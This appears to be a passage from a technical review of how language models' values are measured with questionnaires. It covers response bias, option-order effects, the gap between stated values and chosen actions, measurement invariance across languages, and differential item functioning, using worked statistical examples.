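Centred scores show only which values a model ranks above others, so a model that rates every value highly looks the same as one that rates every value low. Centring is also useless for a questionnaire that measures a single construct with forward-keyed items. If all the items measure economic leftism, the mean contains the leftism as well as the bias, and subtracting it removes both. A researcher also can't estimate the bias on one questionnaire and subtract it on another. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was fairly stable within one inventory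 but less so between questionnaires and behavioural tasks.

*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) probably makes the most careful use of centring with models. Its benchmark uses 104 realistic requests for advice from chatbot logs, Reddit and an advice column. GPT-4o wrote five different replies to each request, and 681 people rated how similar the replies were to their own thoughts, with about 46 people rating each reply. The same people filled in the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. A reply counts as an item for power, for example, only if its similarity ratings have a correlation of at least 0.3 with people's power scores.

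This avoids relying on annotators' judgments of what a text expresses, which are unreliable. When Han and colleagues ran the same check on samples from two older datasets, only 5% of the items in one and 10% in the other matched their original value labels.

Han and colleagues tested 44 models with six prompts, three of which reversed the order of the answer options, and centred the scores. Most models ranked benevolence, security and self-direction high, and power, achievement and tradition low. A bias that shifts every rating equally can't produce that ranking. But the items for each value are all worded in the same direction, so if the reported alphas of 0.76 to 0.96 come from uncentred ratings, they are weak evidence of a coherent trait. Smaller models also scored about the same on every value, and centring can't show whether this reflects balanced priorities or just insensitivity to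 the replies.

Forced choices are another way to avoid the rating scale. A model that has to choose between two actions can't agree with both. But it may prefer whichever option comes first. If the model chooses an action with probability p + a when it comes first and p − a when it comes second, asking in both orders and averaging gives p. This is necessary, though it doubles the number of questions. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 picked the same position up to 92% of the time, and work on survey questions in which models' answers became close to random after researchers corrected for order and labels.

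### Do stated values predict choices?

Even after a researcher removes the bias, the remaining score may still predict nothing outside the questionnaire. Psychologists use the term criterion validity for how well a score predicts something else that the construct should affect, such as which of two actions a respondent chooses.

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov et al., 2026) tested this on 35 model configurations and 5,144 situations, from everyday dilemmas to AI deployment. For each situation, the model rated prewritten responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them shown in both orders, and wrote its own answer. Software estimated which of Schwartz's ten values the written answers expressed. Each model also filled in the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire.

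The questionnaire's ranking of the ten values had almost no relation to the ranking in the free answers, with a median rank correlation of 0.037 across the 14 configurations with enough data. With only ten values, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.33, so the figure for any one configuration is very noisy, and even the median could easily be off by 0.2.

There are other reasons to expect a low number. In classical test theory,

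observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y).

If the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.8 and the scoring of the free answers had a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of 0.6 would shrink to 0.29. The scoring was certainly imperfect, since the main scorer found no value in 47% of the answers, but reliability would have to be extremely low to shrink 0.6 to 0.037. The difference in subject matter probably matters more. None of the questionnaire's portraits concerns the situations in the study. A question about leaving a spouse invites an answer about lawyers and safety, which the software may label "security" whatever the model's general priorities are.

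Agreement was much higher when the situations were the same. In the 17 configurations that gave usable ratings and choices, the models chose the response they had rated higher a median of about 70% of the time, counting tied ratings as half. Chance would be 50%. Two Qwen3.6 models reached about 85%. Ten of the 17 configurations, all instruction-tuned, also passed Chetvergov and colleagues' stricter checks on missing answers and consistency across the four sources of situations. The median for these ten was 73%. The value rankings from ratings had a median correlation of 0.73 with those from choices and 0.43 with those from free answers. The 0.43 may be somewhat inflated, because the same software assigned values to the rated responses and the free answers.

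So a model's rating of a particular response predicts whether it will choose that response. This doesn't show that its rating of an abstract portrait predicts anything, and the World Values Survey is mostly abstract. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, came closer to testing whether abstract answers predict choices. They took 206 questions from the survey and had GPT-4 Turbo write everyday scenarios for each, with two actions that reflect opposite answers. For the question of how important family is, a spouse might suggest that elderly parents move in. Models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Falcon and Bloomz families answered the survey questions and separately rated the actions.

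The correlation between survey answers and ratings of actions was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. It was about 0.4 for two Qwen2.5 models when the researchers sampled written answers, and insignificant or negative for some of the weaker models. A correlation of 0.3 means the survey answer accounts for 9% of the variation in the ratings. The correlations may be weak partly because of how the models rate. A model that gives every action an 8 out of 10 will show no correlation, whatever its values are.

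*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) reports a large gap between the values models state and the actions they choose, but the models were more consistent than the title suggests. Seven models said whether they agreed with each of 56 values in 132 contexts, such as health in Nigeria, and then chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. The main measure, an F1 score, averaged between 0.18 and 0.56 depending on the model, compared with about 0.3 for random answers. As the paper calculates it, F1 ignores every case in which the model both endorsed the value and acted on it, and most cases were of this kind.

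In the raw counts, the stated value and the chosen action matched in 81 to 86% of cases. Because models endorse most values, many matches would occur by chance. If a model endorsed 80% of the values and independently chose actions that expressed 80% of them, the two would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The models matched more often than that, though not by a huge margin.

Each model's mismatches also ran mostly in one direction. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5 rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it. Claude Sonnet 4 did the opposite in 903 of its 1,106. This again looks more like response bias than random behavior, with each model answering yes more readily in one format than in the other.

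People's behaviour doesn't perfectly match their stated values either, a gap psychologists have studied for decades. But this is often because acting on those values requires sacrifice or is inconvenient. A model sacrifices nothing by picking option B in a made-up scenario, so one would expect its answers to agree with each other more closely than a person's words and deeds do.

One response is to stop using questionnaires. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, extract short opinions from free text, such as "everyone deserves equal rights", and use a fine-tuned Llama model to judge which values each one supports or opposes. They applied this method to 17 models and argue that it is more valid than questionnaires. The method avoids the rating scale, but its results depend on the judge. On human blogs, the judge's scores for four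 broad values correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09 with those of an established word-counting method, although that method is itself crude. Chetvergov and colleagues used the same judge as their main scorer, and it found no value in 47% of the free answers.

### When measurement does seem to work

Some researchers find that the questionnaires work well enough under certain prompts. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Serapio-García and colleagues, which reports reliable and valid personality scores for models and finds that the personality also shows in the text they generate. Han and colleagues ran a similar check on values by instructing GPT-4o to prioritise one value at a time and repeating the test. When they told it to prioritise universalism, power, hedonism or self-direction, the score for that value rose more than any other. When they told it to prioritise benevolence, the benevolence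 score rose by only 0.11, while the security score rose by 1.08.

These findings don't necessarily contradict Meyer and colleagues, who treated each model as a single respondent and gave it no character to play. A questionnaire can detect which character a model has been prompted to play even if it detects little when the model has no assigned character. Because a value prior is by definition what a model has without an assigned character, success with assigned personas is only indirect evidence that anyone can measure a prior. Dierking and colleagues' distinction between steerability and the default applies here too.

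Stability without a persona is more relevant. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) gave 21 models the Portrait Values Questionnaire after short conversations about unrelated topics, such as chess, grammar or a joke, and checked whether each model ranked the ten values in the same order every time. With no persona, the correlation between rankings was 0.84 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and 0.73 for Qwen-72B. A uniform bias can't create a stable ranking because it adds the same amount to every value, so these models' answers did depend on the content of the items. For Llama 2 70B, the correlation was 0.47 in the chat version and 0.17 in the base version.

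Kovač and colleagues also tested whether value scores predict donations. Didenko and colleagues report that the correlations were below 0.3. The test compared characters the models were playing, so it is relevant to role-play more than to priors.

All of those models are old now, and newer ones may do better on some tests but not others. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested 47 text-generating models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, by having them answer as 100 real employees. In five of ten product lines, the newest release reproduced the human data less well than an earlier one, and it wasn't clearly better in any of the ten. Their score measures how closely models resemble a sample of people, so it doesn't show whether response bias has fallen.

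Evidence on base models is even scarcer. Meyer and colleagues tested none. Chetvergov and colleagues included 15, but 14 of them produced almost no usable ratings because they did not reply in the required format. Reading the probabilities of the answer options avoids this problem. Shen, Singh and colleagues did this for a few base models and found that rewording the prompt changed the most probable answer more often than in the instruction-tuned versions, even though the probabilities moved less. The options had nearly equal probabilities, so a small shift was enough to change which one ranked first. This is a good reason to compare base models by their whole answer distributions.

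Balanced items also help here, since a researcher can calculate the trait θ and the bias b for a single base model and for its derivative without a panel of 56 models. But random answers still look like moderate ones, with θ = 3 and b = 0. The spread of the probabilities can help to tell them apart, because a centrist model should put most of the probability on the middle option.

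## Measurement invariance across models and languages

Balanced items let a researcher separate a model's position from its tendency to agree, but only if every item relates to the construct in the same way in each language. Suppose an Indonesian translation makes one left-wing statement sound harsher than the English original, so the model agrees with it less in Indonesian. The formulas for trait and bias then attribute half of the drop to the model's position and half to its tendency to agree, although neither has changed.

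A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it relates to the construct it measures in the same way in every group compared. Survey researchers have a standard test for this, and they have argued for a decade about what follows when a questionnaire fails it. Statisticians designed the test for samples of hundreds or thousands of people, so applying it to language models requires deciding what counts as a respondent.

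### The factor model

The test starts from a model of how answers arise. For respondent i in group g, the answer to item j is

x_ijg = τ_jg + λ_jg η_ig + ε_ijg,

where η_ig is the respondent's position on the construct and ε_ijg is noise. The loading λ_jg is the amount by which the expected answer rises when η rises by one unit, and the intercept τ_jg is the expected answer when η is zero. A group might be a country, a language, or models as opposed to people. Sokolov (2018), in the supplement to *The Index of Emancipative Values*, defines three levels of invariance, each of which adds a condition to the one before.

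| Level | Condition | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same items load on the same constructs in every group | The structure of the construct, but no scores |
| Metric | Loadings are also equal (λ_jg = λ_j) | Variances, and relations between the construct and other variables |
| Scalar | Intercepts are also equal (τ_jg = τ_j) | Averages |

If a one-unit move to the left raises the answer by 1 point in English and by half a point in Indonesian, two models that are equally far apart in both languages will look half as far apart in Indonesian. Equal loadings rule this out by giving the scale the same unit in every group, but its zero point can still differ. A group with higher intercepts gets higher scores at every level of η, so comparing averages requires equal intercepts as well.

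Researchers usually test invariance with multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, fitting the model to all groups at once. They first allow each group its own loadings and intercepts, then force the loadings to be equal, and finally force the intercepts to be equal too. If the fit becomes much worse at one of these steps, they conclude that this level of invariance fails. They commonly measure fit with the CFI, which compares the model with one in which the items are unrelated, and the RMSEA, which measures the remaining misfit. They usually want a CFI above 0.90 or 0.95 and an RMSEA below 0.05 or 0.08.

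Separate rules limit how much worse the fit may get. According to *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, which introduces the method to political scientists, researchers following the most popular rule reject metric invariance if the CFI falls by more than 0.01 and the RMSEA rises by more than 0.015. That rule comes from simulations with two groups. For more than ten groups, some methodologists allow the CFI to fall by 0.02 and the RMSEA to rise by 0.03. None of these cut-offs translates directly into an amount of error in an average.

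Scalar invariance often fails when there are many countries, so researchers have developed weaker versions. Under partial invariance, they let the least invariant items differ and require equal parameters on at least two items per construct, or on at least half of the items. Approximate invariance lets every parameter vary a little. If the deviations have a variance of 0.01, for example, 95% of them are within 0.2 of zero. A third method, alignment, estimates the group averages that leave as few large differences in loadings and intercepts as possible.

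### A gap with no difference behind it

For example, a model might have an η of 0 in both English and Indonesian and respond to four left-wing statements, each with a loading of 1. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, its expected answers in English are 3.4, 3.2, 3.0 and 3.6, averaging 3.3. The first statement is the one about government measures to reduce income differences. The Indonesian translation might use a word for "measures" that suggests coercion and lowers agreement by 0.8 whatever the respondent's politics. The expected answers in Indonesian would then be 2.6, 3.2, 3.0 and 3.6, averaging 3.1.

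The model looks 0.2 points less left-wing in Indonesian, although its position is the same. With equal loadings λ and J items, the gap between the two averages is

x̄_Ind − x̄_Eng = λ(η_Ind − η_Eng) + (1/J) Σ_j (τ_j,Ind − τ_j,Eng).

The first term is 0 here and the second is −0.8/4 = −0.2, so the whole gap is an artefact. Sampling more answers would only make the estimate of the artefact more precise.

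Three of the items show no gap and one shows a large gap, which suggests that the one item's translation is faulty and the model's position is the same in Indonesian. But the answers would look the same if the model really were 0.8 further right in Indonesian and the translations of the other three items each happened to raise agreement by 0.8. Researchers prefer the first explanation because it requires one faulty item instead of three. That assumption is reasonable, but the data can't confirm it.

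An artefact that affects all the items is harder to deal with, because the test may not detect it at all. If every intercept changes by c times the item's loading, then

(τ_j + cλ_j) + λ_j η = τ_j + λ_j(η + c),

which is exactly what a real change of c in the construct would produce. When all the items are forward-keyed and have similar loadings, a stronger habit of agreeing in one language takes this form. The questionnaire then passes the scalar test and the gap is still spurious. Reverse-keyed items prevent this, because their loadings are negative.

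Intercepts can differ even when the translation is accurate. Lomazzi, Reinl and Seddig (2026), in *Context Matters*, studied European Values Study questions on how concerned people are about the living conditions of Europeans, immigrants and humanity at large. Earlier work by Lomazzi had found equal loadings across countries but unequal intercepts, mainly because of the items on Europeans and immigrants. The new study, limited to EU members, links the differences to national conditions such as the inflow of immigrants and how close people feel to Europe. The word "immigrant" may bring labour migrants to mind in one country and asylum seekers in another. A language model could plausibly learn both associations from each language's text, and a better translation would not remove the difference.

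### The dispute over the World Values Survey

Many studies compare models with countries on value indices from the World Values Survey, so it matters whether the countries' own scores are comparable with one another. In 2016 José Alemán and Dwayne Woods argued that most are not. As Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) summarise their finding in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, the survey's value orientations lack the necessary configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev (2016) recalls trying much the same test on the self-expression index and finding so much non-invariance that his models did not converge.

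Sokolov tested a related index, Christian Welzel's emancipative values, which combines 12 items on autonomy, equality, choice and voice. He used answers from more than 300,000 people in 99 countries between 1995 and 2014. Even before he compared any groups, every model fit well by RMSEA (below 0.05) but not by CFI (below 0.95). Sokolov gives more weight to the CFI, because badly wrong models can still have a good RMSEA in samples this large. When he compared cultural zones, even configural invariance failed.

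Only the "choice" component, on whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality are justifiable, passed an approximate test of invariance across countries. This complicates research on models, because a model that tends to pick high numbers will look permissive on these items.

Welzel and Ronald Inglehart rejected the standard in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), arguing that a measure should be judged mainly by its links to other variables, not by how well its items agree with each other. In a reply on Rudnev's website, *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), Welzel complained that researchers discard measures for lacking internal coherence even when they are strongly linked to what they should predict.

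The disagreement is partly about what kind of construct the index measures. Factor analysis assumes a reflective construct, one that causes the answers, so the items should correlate. A formative construct is defined by its items, which need not correlate. For example, income and education can define social status even where they are only weakly related. If emancipative values are a formative construct, factor analysis is the wrong test.

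Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, added an argument from arithmetic. Scales have ends, and groups with very different averages cannot have the same correlations between items. For example, if half of a country agrees with statement A and half with statement B, the correlation between the two can be as high as 1. If 95% agree with A and 50% with B, the highest possible correlation is

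(0.5 − 0.95 × 0.5) / √(0.95 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.23,

because so few people disagree with A. Loadings depend on these correlations, so they will differ between the two countries even if everyone understands the statements identically. Welzel and colleagues conclude that a failed test says little about how people understand the items. They also report that non-invariance makes no difference to how their constructs relate to other variables.

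In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) object that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical reason for treating values as formative constructs. They also argue that checking a measure against outside variables already assumes that its scores are comparable, and they give two examples in which ignoring non-invariance distorts the conclusions.

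The circularity is clearest when the outside variable comes from a survey too. Let μ_g and ν_g be a country's true averages on two scales, and let the same national bias b_g, unrelated to either, affect both. Then

Cov(μ_g + b_g, ν_g + b_g) = Cov(μ_g, ν_g) + Var(b_g).

The bias strengthens the link that is supposed to validate the measure, as Sokolov illustrates with a simulation. This bias is less of a worry when the outside variable is something like a record of election results, although it could be related to that as well.

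Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, replied with a mathematical proof that unequal averages on closed-ended scales produce non-invariance. The arithmetic seems right, so a failed test does not prove that respondents understood the questions differently. But the proof doesn't make the averages comparable. The ends of the scale did not cause the 0.8-point shift in the Indonesian income item, and a strong correlation between the index and democracy would not correct it.

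Neither position is very reassuring for someone studying models. Many models give the same extreme answer nearly every time, so the problem with the ends of the scale should be worse for them than for people. Welzel would rely instead on links between survey answers and outside measures, but Shen, Singh and colleagues found these links to be weak when they compared models' survey answers with the same models' ratings of actions.

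Human data also give some idea of how much non-invariance matters in practice. In *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, Yang and Ma (2026) reanalysed ratings of scientists by 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions. The ranking of countries and regions after alignment correlated at 0.971 with the original, but 62 of the 68 changed position, one of them by 15 places. Most of that movement seems to come from dropping two of the measure's four dimensions, which alignment could not handle. For the remaining two dimensions, the correlation between aligned and unaligned rankings was 0.995, and the median change was one place.

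*Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* reaches a similarly mild conclusion about three World Values Survey items on what democracy requires: free elections, civil rights and equal rights for women. Scalar invariance failed across 60 countries, and 37% to 55% of the countries had clearly deviant intercepts, depending on the item. In simulations, the alignment method still produced national averages that correlated above 0.98 with the true ones. A decent scale can therefore probably rank countries in broadly the right order, but not give their exact positions.

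A claim that a model is "closest to Sweden" depends on the exact positions of the model and the countries, and any error in the national averages adds to the error in measuring the model. The short Portrait Values Questionnaire in the European Social Survey may be a safer benchmark. Wightman and colleagues cite two studies that found stronger comparability and metric invariance for it, although metric invariance alone does not justify comparing averages.

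### Who counts as a respondent

The factor model needs respondents who differ from each other. If a single language model answers J items in one language, the researcher can estimate J expected answers, τ_j + λ_j η, but there are 2J + 1 unknowns (J intercepts, J loadings and one position). So a researcher can't test invariance with one language model that answers once in English and once in Indonesian, however long the questionnaire is.

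Sampling the model many times looks like a cheap way to get more respondents, but the variation between samples may be nothing more than noise in the choice of a token. If the researcher asks each item in a new conversation, the answers to any two items are independent draws, so

Cov(x_j, x_k) = 0.

Factor analysis explains the covariance between items, and here there is none, so the estimated loadings would be around zero even for a model with perfectly consistent politics. The answers often hardly vary either. Wightman and colleagues asked ten models European Social Survey questions 20 times each. DeepSeek V4 gave the same answer every time on 15% of the questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 77%.

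Asking all the items in one conversation produces correlations between the answers, because the model's earlier answers are part of the text it is continuing. These correlations reflect the model's consistency within a conversation, so they can't substitute for the differences between people that a human factor model describes.

It makes more sense to treat different models as the respondents, since they do differ in their leanings, but it is hard to find enough of them. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) cites guidelines that recommend ten respondents per item or at least 300 in total, and even Meyer and colleagues' large study had only 56 models. With a sample that small, an invariance test will miss many real differences, so passing it is weak evidence of invariance.

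Models are not independent of each other. Among the 20 models that Didenko and colleagues tested, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT gave identical answers to all 214 questions that both answered, so in effect there were 19 models. If a researcher collected 300 public models from Hugging Face, a large share of them would be derived from Qwen.

The remaining option is to have one model play many different characters as it answers. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, 2023) tried this by giving the BFI-2, a 60-item personality questionnaire, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all long since replaced. With no persona, the answers varied too little for factor analysis, even at higher temperatures. They then gave the models short personas, such as someone who loves to hike, or fixed the first answer and let the model complete the rest. They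 collected 100 questionnaires in each setting.

In human samples, the items form five clear groups, one for each trait. No model reproduced this pattern in any setting, and only GPT-4 showed even limited separation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Configural invariance therefore fails, leaving no shared structure for a multi-group test of loadings and intercepts. A hundred questionnaires is a small sample for 60 items, so sampling error may explain some of the disorder, but it is less likely to explain the failure to separate opposite statements.

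Cipriani and colleagues got further with GPT-4o-mini. They told it to answer as British people of a given age, gender and, in three of the four studies, ethnicity, and compared about 300 simulated respondents per study with a real British sample. On a scale of climate change awareness, even the configural model fitted too badly (CFI 0.894, RMSEA 0.099). On a scale of confidence with information technology, the configural model had a CFI of 0.953, but the CFI fell by 0.016 with equal loadings and by another 0.031 with equal intercepts, so scalar invariance failed.

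Two new scales reached scalar invariance, including one about shame and guilt over using AI. Cipriani and colleagues had developed both by factor analysis of GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers, which favoured items with a clear structure in those answers. The result isn't trivial, because the real respondents' answers still had to fit that structure. But the simulated scores had very different distributions and variances from the human ones, perhaps partly because the researchers averaged the answers from three prompts.

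These scales don't measure political or moral values, and none of the comparisons is between languages. Variation between personas also reflects how a model portrays different people. If a persona sample passes the test, the model's picture of the British public has roughly the right structure, but that is only indirect evidence about the model's own value prior.

Comparing two models in the same language avoids part of the problem. If Llama and its Indonesian derivative both answer the mistranslated income item, both lose 0.8 points and the difference between them is unaffected. This works only if both models interpret the item in the same way. Training on Indonesian text may well change how a model interprets an Indonesian word, so this assumption is least secure when comparing Llama with its derivative, the comparison that matters most for persistence.

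### Stable rankings as a substitute

Ranking models requires less than scalar invariance. If Russian wording raises every model's score by the same amount, or stretches the scale equally for all of them, their order stays the same. Didenko and colleagues built the GYROval benchmark around this idea. Each of its 224 items describes a situation and offers two legitimate courses of action, such as a more obedient one and a more emancipative one. A model's score is the share of its choices that are secular or emancipative.

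The items cover every combination of seven themes, eight aspects of values and four roles for the model: giving advice, acting as an agent, choosing on someone's behalf, and judging someone else's behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the items and three experts reviewed them. Twenty models answered in English. Eleven of them also answered a Russian translation and repeated the English test at a second temperature.

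Didenko and colleagues measured how well the rankings agree with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. For m conditions, it converts to an average correlation between rankings of

ρ̄ = (mW − 1)/(m − 1).

Converting W to an average correlation is useful because W can look high by chance: its expected value for random rankings is 1/m. On the secular axis, the rankings in the four roles had a W of 0.51, which is an average correlation of only 0.35. The table gives the correlations for all the conditions and, in brackets, the value that a perfectly stable ranking would be expected to reach. That value is below 1 for themes and roles because each theme and role has its own items.

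| What changes | Models | Emancipative axis | Secular axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 11 | 0.97 (1.00) | 0.99 (1.00) |
| Language | 11 | 0.90 (1.00) | 0.79 (1.00) |
| Theme | 20 | 0.59 (0.69) | 0.41 (0.44) |
| Role | 20 | 0.65 (0.80) | 0.35 (0.56) |

Didenko and colleagues conclude that the ranking holds even when scores move by more than 20% of the scale. The ranking does hold and scores do move that much, but mostly under different conditions. Scores varied widely between roles, from 0.57 when the model acts as an agent to 0.80 when it judges someone else, and between themes, from 0.55 for science to 0.76 for family. Switching from English to Russian moved a model's score by only about 0.03 on average. The ranking was most stable across languages, where scores hardly moved, and least stable across roles, where they moved most.

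Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second on both axes in every role, but T-lite moved from 19th to 4th on the emancipative axis and gpt-oss-120b from 4th to 18th on the secular axis. The ranking is therefore informative only about the extremes. Didenko and colleagues agree, and explicitly reject the claim that their scores are invariant.

The Russian results are more encouraging for comparisons between languages, but ten of the 11 models moved in the emancipative direction. A translation that made the emancipative options slightly more attractive to every model would produce this pattern. None of the individual changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, with the item as the unit of analysis. In an earlier study by the same group, which used single questions without a described situation, one model's answers often differed more between languages than different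 models' answers did within a language, so a ranking that is stable in one format may not be stable in another.

Even a perfectly stable ranking can't establish which model is closest to a population, which a government would need to know if it wanted a model whose defaults resemble its citizens' views. Suppose three models score 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75 in English, and each scores 0.10 higher in a Russian translation. The ranking is unchanged. But if the Russian public would score 0.63, the second model is closest on the English scores and the first is closest on the Russian scores. GYROval has no human sample, so researchers can't use it to choose between these answers.

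A stable ranking may also have nothing to do with values. In the main test, Didenko and colleagues always showed the two options in the same order. Of the 141 items for which they could automatically identify which option counts towards the score, 129 had that option second. Let p be a model's true rate of choosing the emancipative or secular option, and suppose the model chooses it at a rate of p + a when it comes second and p − a when it comes first. If the other items are similar, the expected score is

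p + (0.915 − 0.085)a = p + 0.83a.

Two models with the same p of 0.6, one with an a of 0.1 and the other with an a of −0.1, would score 0.68 and 0.52, a gap of 0.16 when the whole panel ranged from 0.55 to 0.84. The gap would appear in every role, theme and language, so the ranking would look very stable. In every role, the panel's average share of second-option choices was within 0.006 of its average value score, so we cannot use the published scores to separate emancipative values from a preference for the second option.

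Position can't explain all of the models' choices. They chose the second option much more often in some roles and themes than in others, so they also respond to the content. Didenko and colleagues mention a pilot study that found no substantial effect of order, but they have no record of its size or which models it included.

Didenko and colleagues' experiments on the internals of open models don't settle the matter either. For each model, they calculated the average difference in activations between its two kinds of response and added this direction to the activations while the model was answering. This reversed 50% to 100% of its choices. But if the emancipative option is nearly always second, this direction could represent "second option" just as well as "emancipative". The simplest check is to show every item in both orders, which they plan to do for some of the models.

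## Differential item functioning in value questions

Researchers who find that a questionnaire fails the test for scalar invariance still have to work out which questions are responsible. A question has differential item functioning (DIF) if respondents who stand equally on the construct answer it differently depending on their group. An item j without DIF satisfies

P(x_j | η, g) = P(x_j | η)

for every position η and every group g. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for people, states the same condition for a test as a whole. Strictly speaking, then, a questionnaire is invariant only if none of its items has DIF.

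Items can have DIF without affecting the overall score. If a Spanish translation raises agreement with one left-wing statement by 0.8 points and lowers agreement with another by 0.8, both items have DIF but the average is still correct. Conversely, a general tendency to agree more in Spanish can distort the average without making any single item stand out.

Groups can also differ on an item that has no DIF. Suppose 75% of left-wing respondents and 25% of right-wing respondents agree with an item, whichever language they answer in. If 60 of the 80 people answering in English are left-wing, compared with 20 of the 80 answering in Spanish, and the rest are right-wing, then 50 people agree in English and 30 in Spanish. The item has no DIF, and the gap of 25 percentage points arises because the two groups have different politics.

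### Testing a single item

To tell DIF from a real difference, researchers match respondents on the construct before comparing them, usually by questionnaire score. In an invented example, 80 models answer a left-wing statement in English and another 80 answer it in Spanish. The researcher sorts them into two strata by their scores on the other items, with 40 models per language in each.

| Stratum | English: agree / disagree | Spanish: agree / disagree | Odds ratio |
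|---|---|---|---|
| More left-wing | 30 / 10 | 15 / 25 | 5 |
| Less left-wing | 20 / 20 | 10 / 30 | 3 |

In the first stratum, the odds of agreeing are 30/10 = 3 in English and 15/25 = 0.6 in Spanish, so the odds ratio is 5. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the strata into a common odds ratio,

α = Σ_k (A_k D_k / N_k) / Σ_k (B_k C_k / N_k),

where A_k and B_k are the numbers agreeing and disagreeing in English in stratum k, C_k and D_k are the same for Spanish, and N_k is the total. Here the numerator is (30 × 25)/80 + (20 × 30)/80 = 16.875 and the denominator is (10 × 15)/80 + (20 × 10)/80 = 4.375, so α is about 3.9. Without DIF it would be close to 1.

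Testing specialists usually convert α to −2.35 ln α. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) gives the conventional rule that DIF is large if the absolute value of this number is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. In the example the number is −3.2, with a standard error of about 0.8, so the item has large DIF. For questions with more than two options, researchers instead compare average answers within each stratum and count a combined gap of a quarter of a standard deviation as large.

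Logistic regression can also detect a second kind of DIF. The researcher fits

ln(P(agree)/P(disagree)) = β_0 + β_1 s + β_2 g + β_3 sg,

where s is the matching score and g is 0 for English and 1 for Spanish. If β_2 differs from zero and β_3 does not, the DIF is uniform, meaning that the language changes the odds of agreeing by the same factor at every score. A β_2 of −1.35 corresponds to the common odds ratio of 3.9 in the example. If β_3 differs from zero, the DIF is non-uniform and the effect of language depends on the respondent's politics. Uniform DIF is the counterpart of unequal intercepts in the factor model, and non-uniform DIF of unequal loadings.

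Suppose β_0 and β_2 are 0, β_1 is 1 and β_3 is −0.5. At a score of 2, 88% of respondents agree in English and 73% in Spanish. At a score of −2, 12% agree in English and 27% in Spanish. If each language has equal numbers of respondents at the two scores, the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio is exactly 1, so that method would miss this non-uniform DIF completely. The difference between the odds ratios of 5 and 3 in the earlier example could easily have arisen by chance with so few answers, so it is weak evidence of non-uniform DIF.

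DIF doesn't always mean that an item is faulty. Maeda and Lu fine-tuned language models to predict DIF from the wording of some 42,000 American school test items, then identified the words that most affected the predictions. Many of these words reflected subtopics that the tests include on purpose. The same could be true of value questions. On a scale of traditional values, people answering in Spanish might agree more strongly than equally traditional people answering in English that children should care for elderly parents. If those answering in Spanish do care more about family, deleting the item would remove a real difference.

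Maeda and Lu also note that the analysis needs at least hundreds of respondents per group for each item. Studies of models rarely have that many.

### Anchor items

The matching score is only useful if the items behind it work alike in both groups. Researchers call the items that they assume to do so anchor items. If the loadings are all 1, the average answer to item j changes between English and Spanish by

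d_j = Δ + δ_j,

where Δ is the real difference in position and δ_j is the item's DIF. The researcher observes only d_j. Assuming that δ_j is zero for the anchors makes it possible to estimate Δ as their average shift, and the DIF of any other item as d_j minus that average. But if the anchor translations all lower agreement by 0.3, the estimate of Δ will be 0.3 too low, and every sound item will appear to have a DIF of +0.3.

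Checking the anchor items for DIF requires other anchors, so the reasoning is circular. This is less of a problem when boys and girls take the same exam, because they read identical text. When a researcher compares languages, a translator has rewritten every item, so no item is an obvious anchor. The usual statistical solution is to pick the items whose shifts agree best with each other, which assumes that most of the translations are sound.

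### Why ability tests are easier

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied this approach to tests with right and wrong answers. Item response theory describes the probability that model i answers item j correctly as

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a_j(θ_i − b_j))),

where θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the item's difficulty and a_j is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Dhar and colleagues gave about 100 instruction-tuned models, all with fewer than 20 billion weights, 250 school maths problems in 11 languages and 400 multiple-choice knowledge questions in seven. They estimated the item parameters separately in each language.

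The average correlation between languages was about 0.5 for the difficulty rankings on both tests, but only about 0.1 for discrimination. If the same were true of value questions, the statements that attract the most agreement would usually still rank near the top for agreement after translation, but a statement that separates left-wing from right-wing models in English might not do so in Spanish.

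Dhar and colleagues anchored their DIF test on the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. They left out the discrimination parameter because it was too unstable to provide anchors. On average, 48.3% of the remaining maths items and 31.8% of the remaining knowledge items had significant DIF compared with English. The rate reached 69% for the knowledge items in Swahili. Across both tests, the shifts in difficulty change the chance of a correct answer by roughly 22 percentage points for a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty.

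Some of the flagged items may be false alarms, because the significance test treats the models as independent and many of them are probably derivatives of the same few families. But the average shift, more than one unit of log-odds on each test, seems too big to be mostly noise.

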